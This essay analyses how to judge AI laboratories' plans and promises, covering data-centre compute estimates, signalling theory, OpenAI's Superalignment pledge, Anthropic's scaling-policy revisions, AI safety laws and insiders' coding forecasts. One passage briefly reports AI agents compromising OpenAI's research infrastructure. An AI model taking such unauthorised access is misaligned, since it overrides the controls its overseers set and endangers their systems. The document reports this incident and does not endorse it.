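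In April, the satellite analysis firm SynMax estimated that about 40% of the US data centres due in 2026 would be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies denied this. Builders had started only one of six planned buildings at a 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Texas, according to Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026). These forecasts don't show how late the sites eventually were, but satellite images are stronger evidence of whether a building exists than company denials are.

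Satellite images are much less useful for showing what happens indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with their owners' announced milestones and identifies what the images can't confirm. They can show a roof and rows of cooling fans, but a finished hall could still be without its chips.

### From chips to training compute

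Training compute is the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, so it links a building to a capability forecast. The formula is:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Operations per second is the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for training work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

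Take 100,000 chips that can each do 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. At 35% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 2.5×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 7.6×10²⁶ operations

Outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2×10²⁵ operations, so this run would be nearly 40 times larger. If each chip needs about 2.5 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, the 100,000 chips need 250 MW. A 1 GW campus could then do four times as much computation in the same period, about 3×10²⁷ operations.

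The same method works for an unfinished site. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico campus will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the last quarter of 2028. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the whole campus could do about 1.5×10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation, 20 times the total in the first example. The projection assumes the chips arrive on time.

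A forecast of computing capacity based on gigawatts alone would be too low, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months.

### What hardware leaves open

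The largest unknown in the calculation is how much of a site a company will use to train one model. Epoch AI defines AI data centres as sites that may run experiments, train models and serve users. Pichai said in February 2025 that serving models had taken a growing share of Alphabet's spending relative to training over the previous three years, and that reasoning models would speed up the shift. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $2 billion on serving users. It estimated that most of the rest went on research and experiments, and only a minority on the final training runs of released models.

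Suppose an outsider's count of the 100,000 chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way. Suppose also that utilisation could be 30% to 45%, and that training could last 60 to 150 days and use between a quarter of the site and all of it. The estimate then ranges from about 6×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁷ operations, a factor of 34. Better satellite pictures could remove only the error in the chip count, leaving a factor of 15 that depends on the company's decisions. Even the upper figure isn't a firm limit, because a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

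Better algorithms add a similar amount of uncertainty. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued for the two years it takes to build a typical large site, the site's hardware could do what would have taken about eight times as much hardware when construction began, with a range of about 3 to 28 times. Permits and photographs would not help an outsider narrow that range.

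A company can also spend heavily and still fall behind. In 2025, Meta exceeded its spending plan, but Llama fell short of Zuckerberg's prediction. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in the summer of 2026, when Alphabet was spending about $45 billion a quarter.

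## What holds an organisation to its plan

Suppliers with signed contracts can hold an AI company to its spending plans, but nobody can enforce most of what AI organisations announce. A laboratory that promises a share of its computing power to safety research and then changes its mind usually owes outsiders nothing. How far outsiders should rely on such a promise depends on what the laboratory would lose by making it falsely or breaking it.

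### When words alone carry information

Cheap talk takes nothing to produce, but it can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a figure and a receiver who doesn't, but whose response affects them both. They showed that when their interests differ somewhat, the sender can't credibly report the figure's exact value but may be able to say which of several ranges it falls in.

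A version of the model in *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), taught at MIT, illustrates this. Suppose a laboratory knows how close it is to some capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. Outsiders want to guess correctly, while the laboratory wants them to guess 10 points too high. If they believed its exact figures, it would add 10 to each one, so they can't take those figures at face value. But it can credibly say whether it is below or above 30. Outsiders then guess the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. A laboratory at 20 wants them to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it admits to being in the lower range. The ranges meet at 30 because a laboratory there wants a guess of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65.

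The more the laboratory wants to exaggerate, the fewer ranges it can credibly distinguish. If it wants outsiders to guess only 5 points too high, it can distinguish three. If it wants them to guess 25 or more points too high, nothing it says about its progress is informative. This is one reason a vague announcement can be more believable than a precise one. Sam Altman's "weeks / months" for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may have been about as precise as he could credibly be, although he may not have known the dates.

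Some laboratories probably want to look as advanced as possible, regardless of the truth. In the simplest case, their statements about how advanced they are then carry no information. But they may still be honest about which of their projects is furthest ahead. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying which one is raises the chance of a sale from one in two to two in three. This fits the record of AI plans fairly well, since they have predicted what a laboratory will work on over the next year or two better than they have predicted how good the results will be.

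### What makes a signal costly

Suppose that being believed about a safety promise is worth $100 million to a laboratory, because it attracts staff and customers. A sincere laboratory would do most of the work anyway, so the promise costs it only an extra $20 million. An insincere one would lose $150 million, either by doing work it never intended to do or through the damage when people found out. The insincere laboratory is better off saying nothing, so outsiders can believe any laboratory that makes the promise. The general condition is:

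cost to a sincere organisation < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere organisation

If the insincere laboratory would lose only $50 million, both laboratories would make the promise, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. If the promise cost the sincere laboratory $120 million, neither would make it, and outsiders could learn nothing from their silence. A large expense therefore makes a signal informative only if it deters insincere laboratories without deterring sincere ones.

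*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signaling costs by when the sender incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. This gives four types, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

| Type | When the organisation pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example from the brief |
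|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing unless it backs down | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

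One plan can involve several types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost, but the government has not sunk anything on the day it announces the base. Stargate's $500 billion was likewise not yet sunk when it was announced in January 2025. The finished buildings in Abilene are much better evidence. Part of their cost is reducible, because a company that does train and sell models there will earn money back.

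An organisation may be able to stop paying instalment costs. Quek points out that a promise to pay them may need something else to bind the sender.

Quek also tested the four types in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These results show what people believe, not who keeps their promises, so they may be more useful to an organisation that wants to seem credible than to a forecaster.

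### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Making the commitments in public constrained the companies to some extent, but there was no penalty for breaking them and nobody had the job of checking whether they were kept.

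Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

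The average score was about 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was model-weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the team did not find enough public evidence from the company, which may have kept the commitment without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

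High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Every company passed the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies would want to advertise that anyway. The team gave Meta credit for working with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

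The study therefore can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the team suspects that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments reflected what companies were already doing more than they changed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report their actions on each commitment within, say, six months.

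Vague wording also helped the companies. OpenAI passed the indicator for the commitment to advance AI safety research, although people who worked there say it was failing to keep a much more specific promise about safety research during the same period.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over those four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for this work. Few safety promises have specified an amount and a period, so this one looked unusually easy to check.

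Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. The team published research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

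The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman on the size of the shortfall. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

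The sources were mostly anonymous, and some had fallen out with the company. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Kahn, departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised OpenAI, so their willingness to talk is a fairly costly signal too.

Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends partly on how one reads it. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, not 20% of its total in later years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge was for 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Even at 5% a year, a share of 1% to 2% of OpenAI's total would have been enough only if that total had already grown to between 2.5 and 5 times its July 2023 level.

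The pledge also left unclear who should get the computing power. In its announcement, OpenAI described the new team as its main bet but said that many teams would contribute. In 2024 it told US senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, but people at the company and close to it had generally understood that the computing power was for the Superalignment team.

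The four years run until July 2027, so a lenient grader could still call the result pending. OpenAI has grown so much that a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity must now be a small part of its total, and it could probably deliver that much if it chose to. But the team that had planned its research around the promise no longer exists.

OpenAI was to fulfil the pledge in instalments, through four years of quarterly budgets, and could stop at any point. Most of the benefit came early, since Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Nobody outside OpenAI could see the allocations. The sources told Kahn that the team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever fell from favour after trying to remove Altman in November 2023, though one of them said the shortages had started before that. A forecaster in July 2023 could have seen most of these problems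 by asking who would measure the 20% and what would happen if OpenAI didn't provide it.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't provide them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

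The policy had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, the original allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the pause as unconditional.

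Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But it turned two other commitments into recommendations for the industry, which were to protect model weights from theft by the most capable governments and to make a strong argument that a model able to automate AI research is safe. In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of nonbinding goals.

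Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower and more realistic studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as a security standard that researchers at RAND described as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

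Competition explains much of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In terms of the signalling condition, the disadvantages of the promise to a sincere company had come to outweigh the benefits. A company may then drop a promise that it made sincerely.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had argued for it for about a year, says he would have wanted the change anyway. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He mainly argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Since the company graded its own models, a strict rule could have led to lenient grading. He also thinks staff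 will do more useful work towards ambitious but achievable goals than towards standards nobody knows how to meet.

Critics reply that competition was entirely foreseeable in 2023 and was when the promise mattered most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Others complain that the company cites the lack of regulation as a reason to proceed while doing too little to get regulation passed. GovAI makes a milder version of this criticism and worries that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

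GovAI came to view the change more favourably as it studied it. It already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so it considered an honest statement of the company's limits better than a promise the company would probably break. But it also argues that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that reporting an unacceptable risk while still releasing the model would not have the same effect.

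Karnofsky's argument about distorted grading seems strong to me only as a case against letting a company grade itself. Using an outside judge would have removed much of the incentive to distort the grades while keeping the pause.

 

Anthropic expects the public goals to put pressure on its own staff, and cites its old policy as evidence that this works. That policy made it develop filters to block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it began using them in May 2025. But Anthropic had to have those filters in place to launch a model, and no launch depends on the roadmap goals, so the filters are better evidence that binding requirements work than that public goals do. Anthropic has finished some of the roadmap goals early and postponed or narrowed others. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals, which would be harder to neglect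 quietly, provided it published the figures.

Version 3.0 is probably a better description of what Anthropic will do than the earlier versions were, but a weaker restraint on it. The company may still hold back after dropping the promise. It postponed the pretraining of its next model in November 2026, although no rule required it to.

### When a limit redirects the work

An organisation can keep a promise to limit one activity and still make nearly as much progress overall by using the same staff and chips for something else. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of this in September 2026.

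On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

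These percentages imply that other models already had nearly three times as much computing power as Astra. If the total was 100 units before the restriction, Astra's computing power fell from about 25 units to 10, while the other models' rose from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%.

The data cover one week and one kind of training, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, though staff also reported finding other uses for the chips. The restriction may still have been useful. Its purpose was to make work on Astra more secure, and an hour of computing on an older model may contribute much less to the next frontier model.

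A forecaster needs to know whether a limit applies to one model or to all of a laboratory's work. A promise not to train one model until it is safe may delay that model without slowing the laboratory much. To judge how much Anthropic's six-week delay will slow it down, outsiders need to know when pretraining starts and what the company's chips are doing in the meantime.

### What the law adds

Since 2025, some published safety plans have had legal force. The table lists the main duties for developers of the most powerful models. In California and New York, these duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The strictest EU duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations.

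| Law | What developers must publish or report | What they must follow | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Their own framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Their own framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
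| EU AI Act | A public summary of training data; technical documents and serious incidents go to regulators | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework, but the company still writes the framework. A company that no longer likes a safeguard can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A forecaster can therefore trust a company's account of its current safeguards more than its plans for later ones.

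The EU rules go further because they require developers to reduce serious risks whatever their own plans say. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

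These duties don't cover everything a company publishes about safety. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to break the law just by missing a date on its voluntary roadmap, although it might by making a false statement about its safeguards.

Enforcement has had little time to develop. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that it had to apply those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the penalties, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The European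 Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 may do more by protecting employees who report serious dangers, since employees can see whether the company is following its framework. An EU fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to influence an insincere company's decisions if it expects the Commission to find out.

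Securities law covers a much wider range of plans, including spending and products, but it punishes companies for deceiving investors, not for failing to carry out their plans. Under a 1995 law, investors who sue a listed American company over a forecast or other forward-looking statement generally lose if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false. The law doesn't protect false statements about the present. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

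The 1995 protection does not apply to a company's first share offering. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleads by leaving something out, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they show they investigated properly. Courts can still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, and an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

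A specific statement in such a document therefore deserves more weight than the same words in a podcast, including what Anthropic wrote about automated AI research in its own filing. But the risk of being sued also gives lawyers a reason to remove plans that the company doesn't have to disclose, so a plan's absence from the document is only weak evidence that the company doesn't have it.

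## What insiders' assurances are worth

A company can be sued for a false statement in a share offering, but an employee who says the same thing on a podcast usually risks very little. Outsiders still listen to employees, because insiders have often seen models and results that nobody else has. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. For part of 2022, Anthropic's staff therefore knew of a capable chatbot when almost nobody outside the company did.

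Insiders also have reasons to slant their accounts. An executive may be selling a product, recruiting researchers or raising money. An engineer may be loyal to colleagues, or own shares that would fall if outsiders lost confidence. Confidentiality can stop even a candid insider from sharing the evidence needed to check a claim. It also limits invited evaluators. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. And in a company with thousands of staff, most people know their own team's work well but hear about other teams' work secondhand.

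Honest insiders can misjudge even their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic allowed for this kind of error in *When AI builds itself*, published that June, saying it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

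How far to trust an insider depends on the subject. An insider may know what exists now, so the main questions about such a claim are whether the insider is honest and exactly what the claim covers. A claim about what will exist soon is a forecast, made with better data than outsiders have but without certainty about experiments that nobody has run. An insider who says what the organisation will refrain from doing may describe its current intentions accurately and still be wrong, because other people may make the decision when the time comes.

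### Amodei's coding forecast

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the same event, on 10 March 2025. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

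The forecast had a deadline, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin. In early September, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence from a few months later supports the same conclusion. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States.

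In October 2025 Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was the case on many teams, but "not uniformly". Some coverage omitted that qualification, including The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025).

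Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputed even the narrower version later that month. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counted every script that someone ran once and threw away.

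Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so insiders supplied the correction as well as the original claim. But another employee had told people at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Greenblatt now considers plainly false.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. A company spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%. Cherny was presumably right that he hadn't written any code for two months, but his team makes the tool and uses it more than most. Outsiders should give more weight to his account of his own work than to his estimate for the whole company.

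Anthropic published a more carefully defined figure in June.

| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | Many teams, "not uniformly" |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged code |
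| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | The whole company |
| January 2026 | Company spokesperson | 70% to 90% | The whole company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged code |

If "more than 80%" means less than 90%, Amodei's forecast still hadn't come true for merged code almost 14 months after he made it. His limit was six months, so the slip ratio is at least 2.3. The true share may be a little higher, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. On the looser count that includes throwaway scripts, the forecast may have come true roughly on time.

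### Scoring the forecast

Amodei gave no probability, but Greenblatt suggests reading "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. The forecast failed, so Amodei scores −1.51 bits on the logarithmic score. Someone who had given 80% to "not within six months" would have scored −0.32, about 1.2 bits better. Greenblatt had predicted that the forecast would fail and guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, though he had not given a full set of probabilities beforehand.

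A grader who counts throwaway scripts and accepts that Anthropic reached 90% in time would reverse the result. Amodei would score −0.62 bits and the sceptic −2.32, so Amodei would win by 1.7 bits. The result therefore depends more on what the grader counts than on either person's confidence.

The sceptic could also win the bet and still misjudge what was happening at Anthropic. Until very recently before Amodei spoke, Claude had been writing only a few per cent of the company's merged code. Fourteen months later it was writing more than 80%. By then, an outsider who had dismissed the forecast as salesmanship and expected little change would have been further from the truth than one who had believed Amodei but allowed for a long delay. Amodei probably had good inside evidence, since Cherny recalls that Claude Code took off among Anthropic's staff as soon as they tried it.

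In 2026, Amodei still maintained that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, but also called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He now distinguishes between AI writing 90% of the lines of code, writing all of them, doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and doing all of those tasks. Patel had pointed out that compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in a sense, and that this is a poor measure of how productive programmers are.

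In the same interview, Amodei dated his forecast to "eight or nine months ago", but he had made it nearly eleven months earlier. Anyone who relied on his memory would have set the deadline about two months too late, which is a good reason to record a forecast's date and wording when it is made. His newer forecasts vary too. Nolan reports that in January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Soon afterwards he told Patel it would take "one or two years". An outsider who heard only one of these forecasts would have thought his expectations were more precise than they were.

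### Other dated forecasts by laboratory staff

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, collects and grades forecasts about AI each year. In her *2025 in AI predictions*, most of the graded forecasts about 2025 overestimated progress. She cautions that the sample is skewed, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make striking forecasts about the near future. One of the forecasts came from Elon Musk, who was already running xAI in 2024 when he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Taylor grades that as mostly false.

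Julian Schrittwieser did better in September 2025, when he predicted that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". Taylor's list doesn't give his employer, but he worked at Anthropic at the time, so he counts as an insider.

On the usual measure, his forecast came true early. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on that measure in early 2026, and METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But few employers would say that someone who finishes half of their assignments can work alone for a full day. OpenAI's July figures showed that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help, which suggests that the forecast was at best partly right under a stricter reading.

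Schrittwieser's forecast also needed no inside knowledge, because he argued from METR's published trend. By Anthropic's account, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025, and the older trend was a doubling every seven months. Continuing that trend to the end of June 2026 gives about seven hours, which is within an hour of his figure. Both figures were too low because the doubling time had shortened to about four months.

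Mark Zuckerberg was more specific than Amodei about which code he meant. In 2025 he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI development, and he said he wasn't counting autocomplete. His prediction is a better one to test than Amodei's, but only Meta has the figures to test it.

### Assurances of restraint

Insiders' assurances are weakest as evidence of what a company won't do. For years, many people believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier, meaning that it would keep up with the most capable models but not release one that moved the whole field forward. They had some grounds for this. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Amodei has said that it delayed the first Claude partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and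 an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to push the frontier.

None of these assurances was a published promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors' models on most common benchmarks. A company can decide that it has to lead the field even if it sincerely doesn't want to speed it up.

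Greenblatt thinks several misconceptions were common inside Anthropic, including that "Anthropic won't push the frontier" and that it wouldn't impose large risks because it would follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. He believes that some of the company's leaders knew these beliefs were false and didn't correct them, perhaps because the beliefs made Anthropic look better to its own staff. He doesn't name the leaders or give examples, so outsiders can't easily check this. If he is right, an employee could have given an outsider a sincere assurance that was no more reliable than a rumour. Hearing the same assurance from several employees wouldn't help much if they had all got it from the same source.

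At the March 2025 event, Amodei also said the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far. Less than a year later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Amodei was describing the past, and he added "fingers crossed", but a listener could easily have taken the remark as a reason to expect the commitments to last.

Sam Altman's assurances about GPT-5 were narrower and have held up better. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time". In May he told a US Senate hearing, under oath, that the company had no plans to start in the next six months.

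No public evidence shows that Altman was wrong. But according to the Wall Street Journal, Orion, the delayed project that became GPT-4.5, had been in the works for more than 18 months by December 2024, so it began no later than about June 2023. OpenAI was therefore probably working on GPT-4's successor within weeks of the hearing. This is compatible with what Altman told the senators, since the early work could have been preparation for training. But because a company can choose a model's name shortly before release, "we are not training GPT-5" is weaker evidence about its work than it seems.

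Altman never said that OpenAI had paused, and at MIT he mentioned that it was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. Someone who wanted to know whether OpenAI was slowing down should have asked how much computing power it was using to train models, whatever they were called, and whether it would tell anyone if that amount changed.

### Google's safety report and Kavukcuoglu's interview

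In October 2026 Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, and in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with much of Google DeepMind's recent progress. Most outsiders learned of his remark second-hand. The News International reports that he called self-improvement a "major factor", while Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, writes "significant factor". Both paraphrase the same interview. Faridi's wording repeats the adjective in Google's finding, which makes the finding and the remark look more opposed, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on a word that may not be Kavukcuoglu's.

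Whether the statements conflict depends on how big the recent leap was. Suppose Google's models improved 1.5 times as fast as before, and AI's help accounted for half of the extra speed. Kavukcuoglu could fairly call that a major factor. But AI would have made progress only 25% faster, so an assessor looking for something like a doubling could fairly find no significant acceleration. If the models had improved three times as fast, half of the extra speed would be enough to double the rate of progress, and the two statements would be very hard to reconcile.

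A laboratory can also hand over most of its coding to AI without speeding up much. Suppose coding takes up a quarter of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it five times as fast. The experiments, training runs and decisions still take as long as before, so the whole project takes 80% of the original time, which makes it only 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic describes a similar bottleneck in its own work, where people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

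Google's figures fit this explanation. The News International reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (roughly three quarters or more) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. If AI's share of the code translated directly into speed, Google should have noticed a large acceleration over those five months. The figures also support Greenblatt's view that 90% is less impressive than it sounds. He guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

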